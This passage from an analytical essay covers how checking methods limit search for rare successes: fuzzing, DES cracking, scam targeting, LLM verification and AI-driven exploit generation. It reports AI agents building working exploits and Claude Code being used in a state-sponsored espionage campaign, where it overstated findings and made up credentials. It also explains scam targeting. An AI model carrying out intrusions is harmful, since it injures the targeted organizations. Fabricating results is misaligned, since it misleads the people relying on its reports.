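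Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two teams can misread an ambiguous sentence in a specification in the same way, and the comparison will not reveal the mistake.

*Metamorphic testing*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 1998, needs only one program. It compares the program's answers to related questions. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate it with the sine function. Few people know the sine of 12, but a basic property of the function is that

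sin(x) = sin(π − x)

for every x. The tester therefore runs the program on 12 and on π − 12, which is about −8.858, and checks that the answers are equal, allowing for rounding. A correct program returns about −0.5366 both times. Suppose the program treats its input as degrees when it should use radians. It will return 0.2079 for the first input and −0.1540 for the second. The mismatch exposes the fault, and the tester still doesn't need to know the sine of 12.

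The test is only a partial oracle. A program that always returns zero would pass, and so would one that returns twice the right answer. A second relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches both faults, because the left side equals 0 in one case and 4 in the other. Each additional relation can rule out more wrong programs, but someone has to think of it. Barr and colleagues regard automating that step as the biggest challenge for the method.

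The relations don't have to be mathematical. Adding a word to a web search should not increase the number of results, and on a map where every road runs both ways, the shortest route from A to B should be as long as the shortest route back. These checks can run on any number of random inputs, so they make it possible to search broadly for bugs that don't cause crashes.

### How an attacker's task differs

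A tester and an attacker can run the same fuzzer on the same program and save the same files. Manès and colleagues report that attackers routinely used fuzzing, and that software companies adopted it to find weaknesses before attackers did. The tester hopes the oracle will accept the program's behaviour, while the attacker is looking for behaviour it rejects. When the oracle wrongly accepts a faulty run, the tester misses a fault and the attacker misses a success. When it wrongly rejects a good run, both waste time on a false alarm.

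A tester has to compare everything the program does with what its designers intended, while an attacker usually needs to recognize only one kind of violation. For example, a program that predicts the climate a century from now is non-testable in Weyuker's sense, because nobody knows the right answer. Someone who wants to use it to steal files from the computer it runs on doesn't need the right answer, and only has to see whether the files arrive. But an attacker who wanted to make the predictions less accurate would, like the tester, have no way to check the result.

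An attacker can also tolerate an oracle that misses far more. If one attempt in 1,000 works and the oracle has a one-in-ten chance of detecting each working attempt, the attacker will still find a success about once every 10,000 attempts, which may be plenty. A tester wants to find every serious fault, so an oracle that cannot detect a whole class of faults is a serious problem no matter how many tests the tester runs, and a clean result does not show that the program is safe. The same gap matters to an attacker only if every weakness they could use belongs to that class.

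The attacker's task is harder in one respect, because a tester may find any crash worth reporting, whereas an attacker who wants to take control of a computer may have no use for most crashes. For this attacker a crash is a *proxy signal*, which indicates something correlated with success rather than success itself. Some tools try to rank crashes by how useful they would be to an attacker. Microsoft's !exploitable gives its highest rating to a crash in which the program tried to execute an invalid instruction, since this suggests that an attacker could redirect the program, and a low rating to a division by zero. Manès and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically studied whether such rankings were correct.

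Testers also tend to know more about the program than attackers do. They usually have its source code, which AddressSanitizer needs because it adds its checks during compilation. Outsiders can do the same with open-source software. For other programs, slower tools can add checks to the compiled program, so an attacker without source code may still get the signal, but more slowly.

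## How false alarms limit the value of more attempts

An oracle that wrongly flags one run in a hundred causes little trouble when the program under test fails often, but in a search for something rare it produces far more false alarms than detected successes. The ratio depends on the oracle's detection rate t, its false alarm rate f and the probability p that an attempt works.

### The share of flags that are real

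Out of N attempts, about Np work, and the recognizer flags Npt of them. The other N(1 − p) fail, and it flags N(1 − p)f of those. *Precision* is the share of flagged attempts that really worked. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If one attempt in 10,000 works, 100,000 attempts will include about 10 successes. A recognizer with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent will flag about 9 of them, along with about 1,000 of the 99,990 failures. Its precision, the share of flagged attempts that are successes, is then 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9 percent, even though it classifies 99 percent of all attempts correctly.

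With a false alarm rate of one in a million, the same 100,000 attempts would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms, and precision would be about 99 percent.

Writing the formula as odds shows which of the numbers matters most:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × t / f

A flag from the recognizer multiplies the odds that an attempt succeeded by t/f, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. In the first example t/f is 90, which improves the odds from 1 to 9,999 to about 1 to 111. Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would lift precision only from 0.9 to 1.0 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would lift it to 8.3 percent. A flag is more likely right than wrong only if f is below about 9 in 100,000, and this limit falls in proportion to p. Crash checks often meet this standard, but the judges that researchers use to score jailbreaks often don't.

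### Stopping at the first flag

Many searchers stop as soon as the recognizer flags something. The probability that it flags any given attempt is

s = pt + (1 − p)f

and the probability that the attempt both works and gets a flag is pt. The chance that the first flag is real is therefore pt/s, which is the precision. It makes no difference whether the flag comes on the third attempt or the three-thousandth, because the earlier attempts say nothing about this one if all are independent and equally likely to work.

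Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the resulting chance of success for a search of up to N attempts:

chance of success = precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The same formula holds for a searcher who makes all N attempts and then picks one of the flagged ones at random. More attempts raise only the second factor, the chance that the recognizer flags at least one attempt. The table applies the formula to the two recognizers above.

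| Attempts | Coverage | Chance of success, f = 1% | Chance of success, f = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.009% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.57% | 0.90% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.89% | 8.6% |
| 100,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.89% | 98.9% |

The two recognizers perform equally well with a single attempt and similarly with 100, but with the worse one, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first 500 attempts. Iyengar proves that false alarms can lower the chance of success by at most N times f, compared with a recognizer that has the same detection rate and no false alarms. A recognizer that is adequate for a small search can therefore be far too unreliable for a large one.

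Unlike false alarms, missed successes hurt most when there are few attempts, because a searcher with many attempts can wait for another success. Iyengar found this in data from an AI agent that repairs software, where a language model scored each repair. With one attempt per task, rejecting repairs that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the filter rejected correct repairs and there were no other attempts to replace them. Iyengar's method for planning a search used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

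A searcher with several targets should therefore also move on from each target after its first flag and spend the remaining attempts on the others. When Iyengar simulated this on competitive programming problems, the share solved rose by an average of 0.56 percentage points for the same total budget. The gain was small partly because the models could never solve most of the problems.

### When a flag is worth acting on

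Low precision doesn't always make a search worthless. A prospector who finds gold in one hole out of 100 may do very well if holes are cheap to dig. Let G be the gain from acting on a real success and C the cost of acting on a false alarm. The average attempt then brings in ptG and loses (1 − p)fC, so searching pays only if

ptG > (1 − p)fC

which is the same as requiring precision to be greater than C/(G + C). If making an attempt also costs something, the difference between the two sides has to cover that as well.

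In the example with a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the search is profitable only if a success is worth more than 111 times what a false alarm costs. With a rate of one in a million, it is profitable even if a false alarm costs almost 90 times what a success is worth. This condition does not depend on the number of attempts, N, so if the average attempt loses money, making more attempts increases the total loss in proportion.

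Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, applied this reasoning to online fraud. An attempt here is the pursuit of one person, and p is the share of people who would end up paying, whom Herley calls viable targets. The scammer pursues a share t of the viable people and a share f of everyone else. G is the net profit from a person who pays, and C is the cost of pursuing one who doesn't. Among N people, the expected return is

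(ptG − (1 − p)fC) × N

A scammer who pursues everybody has a true positive rate (t) and a false positive rate (f) of 1, and makes money only if the fraction of people who are viable (p) is greater than C/(G + C), where G is the gain from a viable person and C is the cost of a failure. If 1 percent of people are viable, each viable person has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

A more selective scammer can score people by how promising they look and pursue only those above some threshold. Raising the threshold avoids false alarms but loses some viable victims. Herley works through a case in which the score ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90 percent of the time, and a success gains nine times what a failure costs. If one person in 10 is viable, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82 percent of the viable people and 18 percent of the others. If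 only one in 100 is viable, those figures fall to 34 percent and 1.3 percent. A tenfold fall in the number of viable people thus reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

The effect gets stronger as viable people become rarer. With the same scoring and a gain of 100 times the cost, a drop from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold. Variety among viable people also protects them. Suppose the 1 percent of viable people in the earlier case fell into 20 equal groups, each vulnerable to a different scam. The most profitable strategy would then catch about 2 percent of them instead of 34 percent.

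This is how Herley explains why scammers mention Nigeria even though many people know it as the mark of a scam. The emails promise a share of a fortune to people who will first send some money. On one website that catalogues them, 51 percent mentioned Nigeria and another 34 percent mentioned another West African country. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with anyone who replies takes a lot of work. A more believable story would attract more replies, mostly from people who would see through the scam before paying. An absurd story puts these people off at the start, leaving the most gullible to reply. The email works as a recognizer with a very low false alarm rate, and the recipients do the sorting. The explanation fits the arithmetic well, although Herley had no data on what differently worded emails earn.

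Herley also points out two difficulties for anyone searching for rare successes. First, building an accurate recognizer usually takes many examples of success, perhaps hundreds, but when successes are rare, the searcher needs the recognizer to find those examples. Second, the searcher may run out of money before succeeding. An attacker whose attempts cost $20 each and succeed one time in 1,000 has about a 60 percent chance of spending $10,000 before the first success. At that point the attacker can't tell whether this was bad luck or the plan was a mistake.

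### Filtering in stages

A recognizer with a tiny false alarm rate may take too much time or computation to use on every attempt. The usual solution is to run a crude test that needs little computation first, and use the recognizer only on attempts that pass. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, did this in the machine it built to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then a widely used cipher. The EFF published the design in 1998 in the book *Cracking DES*.

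DES has 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. To find the right one without knowing the message, the machine relied on the fact that wrong keys produce gibberish. It tested each key as follows:

1. A chip used the key to decrypt one block of eight bytes, and checked whether every byte was a character that the message might contain. Letters, digits, spaces and a few punctuation marks account for 69 of the 256 possible bytes, so a random byte passes about one time in four. All eight pass about one time in 65,536.
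2. If they all passed, the chip decrypted a second block with the same key and checked it in the same way.
3. If that block passed too, the chip stopped and reported the key to software on an ordinary computer, which examined the result more carefully.

The first check reduced the 72 quadrillion keys to about 1.1 trillion, and the second reduced those to about 16.8 million. Only one of the reported keys was right, so the chips had a precision of about one in 17 million. EFF's key counts round 69/256 down to a quarter. Without the rounding, about 56 million keys would remain after the second check.

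The software could deal with false alarms faster than they arrived. EFF planned for the whole machine to test 92 billion keys a second, enough to try every possible key in about nine days. At that rate, the software would receive about 21 false alarms a second. The designers expected to lose less than 1 percent of the search time to them. The crude test also kept the chips simple enough to build by the hundred.

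When an attempt must pass several tests in turn and the tests' errors are independent, their detection rates multiply, and so do their false alarm rates. Three tests that each have a detection rate of 99 percent and a false alarm rate of 1 percent together have a detection rate of 97 percent and a false alarm rate of one in a million. The last test can be expensive because few attempts reach it. Out of 10,000 attempts, only about one false alarm gets past the first two tests, so an expert who charges $100 per check would cost about $100 plus the cost of checking any real successes, instead of $1 million to check every attempt.

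Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used the same arrangement to choose among a language model's answers. They had the model write 200 answers to a question and then check each answer 50 times, which they estimated would cost about $650 per question. On most of their question sets they began with 10 checks per answer, dropped answers that passed fewer than a fifth of them, and limited how many copies of the same final answer went forward. This cut the cost to about $200.

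### Asking again

Independent checks are not always possible. If an interceptor had only one block of a message, EFF's procedure was to give the chip two copies of it. The second check then passed every key that had passed the first, leaving the software with 1.1 trillion keys to check instead of 16.8 million.

Repeated judgements by language models can fail in a similar way. Precision depends on the ratio t/f, so more votes on an attempt improve precision only if they raise that ratio. Iyengar tested this with published verdicts from eight judge models, comparing one randomly chosen judge's verdict with the majority of nine such verdicts.

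On a set of competition mathematics problems, taking nine verdicts raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. The second increase was proportionally larger, so the ratio of correct to wrong acceptance rates fell slightly. The share of problems solved hardly changed. A majority vote makes a mistake more certain when the judges share it, and a third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

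On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, extra verdicts cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct ones by 7 percent. The share of questions answered correctly rose by 1.2 percentage points with four attempts per question and by 4.8 points with 64. The only way to find out whether extra verdicts will help is to test the judges on attempts whose outcomes are known.

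### Hard tasks and weak models

The claim that precision does not depend on N assumes that all tasks are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, the easy tasks get solved early, and later attempts are at the hard ones, where a flag is more likely to be false.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on two sets of short programming tasks. Each task came with a few unit tests, which served as the recognizer. Other researchers had written many more tests for the same tasks, which showed whether a program that passed the original tests was correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off anything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they used only whole numbers.

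Their theoretical model of repeated attempts divides the tasks into easy ones (58 percent), which the language model solves on 87 percent of attempts, and hard ones (42 percent), which it solves on 13 percent. The unit tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. These values approximate the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. If the searcher submits the first program that passes, the probabilities are as follows.

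| Attempt | Chance that the search ends here with a correct program | Chance that it ends here with an incorrect one | Precision at this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 38% |

From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If an incorrect program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the searcher should stop after two attempts. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does more than about five times as much, the searcher should not use the model at all. With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks that end with a correct program rises from 56 to 72 percent, but the share that end with an incorrect one rises from 11 to 28 percent.

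Stroebl and colleagues found similar limits with actual programs. When the penalty for an incorrect program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for making more attempts. For some other models, precision fell much more slowly, and the best number was much higher when the penalty for errors was low. The researchers could not explain the difference.

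They also found that weaker models had lower precision. For some models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. No number of attempts could have closed that gap with the same tests. These models are long out of date, but the same limit applies to any model whose mistakes can pass the tests. Much of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests, so better tests would have helped a good deal.

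Iyengar's analysis of the same data measures f, the share of failures that the recognizer flags, which here means the share of incorrect programs that pass the original tests. Among 17 models, f tended to be higher for stronger ones. It was 1.5 percent for the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 percent for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues instead measured the share of flags that are false, which also depends on p, and found that it was higher for weaker models. Both findings can hold at once. For example, if the tests accept every correct program, a model that is right 10 percent of the time with an f of 1.5 percent has a precision of 88 percent, while one that is right 90 percent of the time with an f of 31 percent has a precision of 97 percent. The stronger model's mistakes are more likely to pass the tests, but it makes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

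### Choosing the highest score

A searcher who ranks attempts, instead of accepting the first one that passes, may still fail to pick the better ones that a larger collection should contain. On the mathematical word problems that Brown and colleagues used, results from selecting answers with reward models and majority voting levelled off at about 100 attempts, while coverage kept rising.

*When More Sampling Hurts* explains that voting stops improving because, as attempts accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 35 percent with a vote among three attempts and to about 2 percent with a vote among 101, even though at least one of the 101 attempts is almost certainly right.

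When attempts are scored, the outcome depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar proves that as attempts increase, the chance of success approaches the precision at the top of the scale, which may be higher or lower than the average precision of all accepted attempts. Picking the answer that one combined scoring system rated highest gave 86 to 93 percent correct on the competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81 percent when judges only accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions, the same system reached only about 43 percent, worse than consulting a single judge once.

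Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence that better checking can raise the limit. They had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, check each of its own answers 50 times by rewriting it as a formal proof and looking for errors. They chose the answer with the highest average verdict, comparing the leading answers directly if their scores were close. On a 15-question high-school mathematics exam, the model solved one question with a single attempt, four by voting among 200 attempts, and eight with this method. At least one of the 200 attempts was correct on 11 of the questions, so the method still failed to recognize some correct answers.

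On one question, only one of 200 answers was correct, while 124 gave the same wrong answer. The correct answer received an average score of 98 percent, the best wrong answer 76 percent and the most common answer 36 percent. Ranking by score therefore put the correct answer first, but a simple accept-or-reject verdict would probably not have been enough to identify it. On questions from an earlier exam, the checks rejected about 7 percent of correct answers and accepted about 7 percent of incorrect ones. At those rates, with one correct answer in 200, only 6 percent of the accepted answers would be correct.

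The researchers also looked only at questions for which at least one answer was correct. On these, the checker's choices became more accurate as the number of attempts grew, even though more attempts also meant more wrong answers it could choose. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that some correct answers are easier to recognize than others, because they justify every step, and a larger collection is more likely to include one of these. On this explanation, the detection rate varies between successes, and the search needs only one that is easy to detect.

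These results come from single runs, and the exam was very short. The method did slightly worse than voting on one set of olympiad questions, which the researchers attributed to the unusual format. The results are still compatible with those of Stroebl and colleagues, because that study added only attempts and kept the same tests. Zhao and colleagues also added checks, up to 50 for every answer, and saw the largest gains when attempts and checks increased together.

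### When a person has to check

A search for software flaws can produce written reports instead of crashes, and someone then has to read them. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan gave o3, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux kernel containing a vulnerability that Heelan had already found by hand. As Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, reports, o3 found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, concluded in 66 that there was no flaw, and produced 28 false reports. (The published figures add up to 102.)

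By those figures, about 22 percent of the reports were correct, so reading them is worthwhile if finding the flaw is worth more than 3.5 times the effort of investigating a false report. A serious flaw in the Linux kernel easily meets that condition. The result covers only one flaw, but Heelan knew exactly what a correct report would contain, so correct and false reports were easier to count accurately than they would be in an ordinary search.

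Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, including the same flaw, and ran it another 100 times. It found the known flaw only once. But while reading the other reports, Heelan noticed one that described a similar flaw nobody had known about, and it turned out to be real. Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to useless ones at about 1 to 50, so a discovery has to be worth the effort of dismissing about 50 false reports.

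Some of o3's earlier reports had pointed out that the obvious fix for the first flaw was inadequate, which Heelan had missed when proposing that same fix. But because so many reports were false, Heelan wasn't sure of reading each one carefully enough to notice this in a real search. In reply to a reader, Heelan wrote that it doesn't matter if 99 percent of a model's output is nonsense, as long as there is a way to verify the results and filter out the nonsense.

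## Software vulnerabilities: attackers who can check their own success

When Heelan searched for flaws with o3, a person had to read every report. Someone who wants a working exploit can often do without the reader, because a computer can run each attempt and see what it achieves. In January 2026, Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, set out two conditions under which an organization can buy exploits with computation:

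1. An agent built on a language model can search for a solution without human help. It needs suitable tools, somewhere to try things out, and enough ability to make sensible decisions, so that spending more computation explores more of the possibilities.
2. The agent can verify its solution with a check that is accurate and fast and doesn't involve a person.

If both conditions hold, the organization's output depends mainly on how many tokens it can afford, and much less on how many skilled hackers it employs. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies charge for them.

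Heelan tested this on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. It had a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker might be able to use) that nobody had made public. Heelan asked agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to turn the flaw into working exploits in six scenarios with different protections and goals. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

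Most of the challenges took less than an hour. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. The hardest challenge needed a larger budget. GPT-5.2 solved it in just over three hours with 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or about $150 including the other agents Heelan ran in parallel.

In some scenarios, the exploit had to make QuickJS start another program, and Heelan used a simple check for success. A checking program waited for a network connection from the program the exploit was supposed to start. QuickJS could not normally start other programs or connect to a network, so if the connection arrived, the exploit had worked.

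In general, an attacker can check an exploit by picking an action that the target forbids, running the exploit, and testing whether the action has become possible. A failed exploit almost never makes the action possible by accident, so the false alarm rate is close to zero and extra attempts remain useful even in a very large search. Heelan could solve harder challenges by spending more, and the budget ran out before the models reached their limit. Because the check tests only the outcome, it also works on methods that the person running it has never seen, such as GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest challenge, which was new to Heelan.

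QuickJS is an easier target than most that attackers care about. The JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox have about ten times as much code and are at least ten times as complex. The exploits also relied on known gaps in the protections, as human attackers' exploits usually do. Heelan expected the results to carry over to harder targets, but thought the only way to be sure was to spend the tokens to test this. Heelan urged AI companies to try their models on targets such as Firefox and the Linux kernel and publish the results, even if they found no exploits.

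### A detector for memory errors

Anthropic published results of this kind three months later, when it announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search that worked roughly as follows:

1. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection.
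2. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
3. Starting with the highest-rated files, the researchers assigned an agent to each one and asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, formed guesses and ran the program to test them.
4. The agent either reported that it had found nothing or submitted a report with a demonstration of the flaw.
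5. Another copy of the model reviewed the report to filter out flaws that were real but trivial.

Giving each agent a different file made it less likely that hundreds of them would find the same flaw.

The researchers concentrated on memory errors, partly because these are easy to verify. To recognize them, they used AddressSanitizer, which stops a program when it misuses memory and which they call a "perfect crash oracle". They had earlier used it with Opus 4.6, a less capable model, to find 112 flaws in Firefox, and every one was real. That is strong evidence of high precision, because if even 2.6 percent of such reports were false, a run of 112 without a mistake would happen only about one time in 20.

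The word "perfect" applies only to false alarms. The 112 correct reports give no indication of how many flaws the search overlooked.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws. The most serious was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this price makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

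The $20,000 figure also reflects some hindsight. If each run had a one in 1,000 chance of finding that flaw, a search of 1,000 runs would miss it 37 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of finding it would require about 3,000 runs, costing up to $60,000. The runs covered different files, so their chances were not equal, and the money also paid for finding the other flaws. Even so, the price of a single successful run is a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend.

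In FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, flaws were found through better attempts rather than a better way to recognize success. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and produced no false alarms. One of the flaws had survived 16 years of testing, including extensive fuzzing. It crashes the program, which a fuzzer would have detected, so the earlier fuzzers had never produced a video that triggered it.

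### From a crash to an exploit

A crash is only a proxy signal for an attacker who wants to control a computer, and few of the crashes that Carlini and colleagues recorded gave complete control. They ran their models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and graded the worst crash each run could produce, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control of the program's execution at tier 5. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest tiers, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and complete control in ten cases, or about one crash in 60. Opus 4.6 had caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the lowest tiers and only one at tier 3.

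The two models differed even more in exploiting known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Both models had access to a good recognizer, so the improvement came from the generator.

Mythos Preview found many memory errors in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans did not produce a working remote exploit for any of them. It did build exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it.

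Trying to write an exploit can also be a better test of whether a flaw is usable than reading the code. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the researchers might at first have judged one flaw unusable because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. Mythos Preview's working exploit showed that the protection did not apply to that flaw.

Two of the Linux exploits took the researchers several days to check and write up, and they expected their explanations to contain mistakes. They had little doubt that the exploits worked, because running them gave full control of the machine. An attacker could use that control without being able to explain the exploits.

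### Flaws that trigger no alarm

A *logic bug* is a gap between what a program does and what its specification or security rules require, such as a login page that accepts a blank password. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their nearly perfect way of validating the model's reports does not work for these flaws. The model has to work out what the code is for and judge whether its behaviour fits that purpose. They found that it could do this reliably and that it discovered several ways to log in without a password or gain an administrator's powers. But most of these flaws were still secret when they wrote, so outsiders could not check them.

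Logic bugs and other flaws that the detector cannot catch can make up most of a program's vulnerabilities. One example is curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs in billions of devices. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from autumn 2026 report that curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year. Only 14 of them, or 17 percent, came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. Such mistakes may make up a larger share in other software, since curl's developers have been fuzzing their code for years and have presumably removed many of its memory errors.

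An attacker with a definite goal can recover much of the lost signal. Someone who suspects that a login page has a flaw can install a copy, create an account and try to log in without the password. Heelan's principle applies here too, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. The hard part is choosing what to test, because a person or a model has to propose a specific rule that the program might break.

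When no such test is available, people have to review the reports. Carlini and colleagues had security contractors examine 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The contractors gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases, and a rating within one level of the model's in 98 percent. These figures measure agreement about severity, not the false alarm rate or how many flaws the model missed.

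Later reviews covered more findings, and their severity ratings matched the model's less closely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its programme to find flaws in important software, gives results for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Independent security firms assessed most of them. About five months after the programme began, Garrity (2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

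| Review | Findings reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, April | 198 reports | Contractors gave 89% the same severity as the model |
| Anthropic, May | 1,752 rated high or critical by the model | 90.6% were real; 62.4% were real and high or critical |
| Garrity, about five months after launch | Findings rated by both the model and maintainers | The model rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers rated 51.3% that way |

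Most of the findings were real, but the model tended to overrate their importance. The May sample could reveal only overrating, because it left out findings the model had rated medium or low. Maintainers know their own software better than outside contractors do, but they may also be reluctant to accept ratings that create more urgent work.

Garrity also questions Anthropic's figure for real findings, because the company's public list contained 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. This comparison is weak evidence, because another 2,096 findings had gone to maintainers and had no confirmed fix, and withdrawing a report may take less time than repairing a flaw. The withdrawn findings were about 9 percent of the list, which would be compatible with a precision of about 90 percent if the rest proved to be real.

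By May, Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them, but the search continued. Anthropic (2026) reports that it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects as of November 2.

### Bug reports without a recognizer

Many people have also used AI to search for flaws without any way of checking the results. In May 2025, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the project had never received a valid security report made with AI help. Two months later, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20 percent of that year's submissions were "AI slop" (worthless AI-generated material). Only about 5 percent of all submissions had described genuine vulnerabilities.

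Many of the people who sent these reports were probably sincere. In slides from early 2026, Stenberg noted that many reporters believed they had found something, and that users could not tell an AI's lies from the truth. The model had given them a plausible account of a flaw, which they had no way to verify.

The payments made matters worse. Since 2019, curl had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine reports, or over $1,100 each. At that rate, a report with a one in 100 chance of being right was worth about $11 on average to its sender, probably more than it cost to generate. The sender lost almost nothing if the report was wrong, but the developers had to spend time checking it, so they were in effect recognizing success for other people's searches. An attacker can't rely on the developers to do this, since they would learn about the flaw before the attacker could exploit it.

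The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) says that worthless reports were no longer a problem by April, although reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025. The share that described confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 percent, at least as high as before the flood. The end of payments can't be the whole explanation, because people on more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

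Better models are a likely cause, and part of the improvement may be that they can now test their own claims. By autumn, Stenberg found that reports often came with a good demonstration that triggered the problem. Producing one used to be difficult but now takes only a prompt or two. Someone who asks for a demonstration and runs it has a way to recognize success, even if they don't understand the code.

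In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code. The model checked each suspected flaw by rereading the relevant code, and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports that curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about documented behaviour. None of the five was a memory error, so even a perfect crash detector would not have helped to tell the real vulnerability from the rest.

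In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, along with files for reproducing the problems. The developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the weakness it warned about.

This second scan had a precision of 91 percent if any real defect counts as a success, but 11 percent if only vulnerabilities count. Demonstrating that a program behaves in a certain way does not establish whether that behaviour endangers anyone, and curl's developers had recently become stricter in judging this. Stenberg finds that AI models are still bad at distinguishing vulnerabilities from other bugs, and that human reporters are too.

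### Searching offline and searching live

All of these were *offline searches*, run on copies of the software, so a failed attempt wasted only computing time. In *live search*, the attacker makes attempts on the real target, where the defenders may notice a failure and end the search. Heelan regards the ability to search offline as a possible third condition for turning computation into results. An attacker can develop an exploit offline and then use it, but getting into a company's network, moving through it, staying there and taking data out all require some live search.

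A rehearsal can't cover everything, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which machines the network contains, how their owners have set them up or who is watching. Suppose an intrusion takes ten steps, each attempt at a step works half the time, and each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of giving the attacker away. Under the earlier formula for a search that a failure can end, the attacker has an 83 percent chance of getting through any one step but only a 16 percent chance of completing all ten. Offline, the same attacker could keep trying until every step worked.

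Partial rehearsal can still help a lot. If practice on similar systems raised the success rate of each attempt from 50 to 90 percent, the chance of completing all ten steps would rise from 16 to 80 percent.

A recognizer that reports false successes is especially harmful in a live search, since acting on one may alert the defenders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case where this was a practical concern. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

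Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval before it attacked a system, used stolen passwords to move further into a network or made the final decision on which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check every result it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures how much of the work Claude did, whether or not it was correct, so it is compatible with these errors, although SC Media saw a tension between them and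 the high degree of autonomy.

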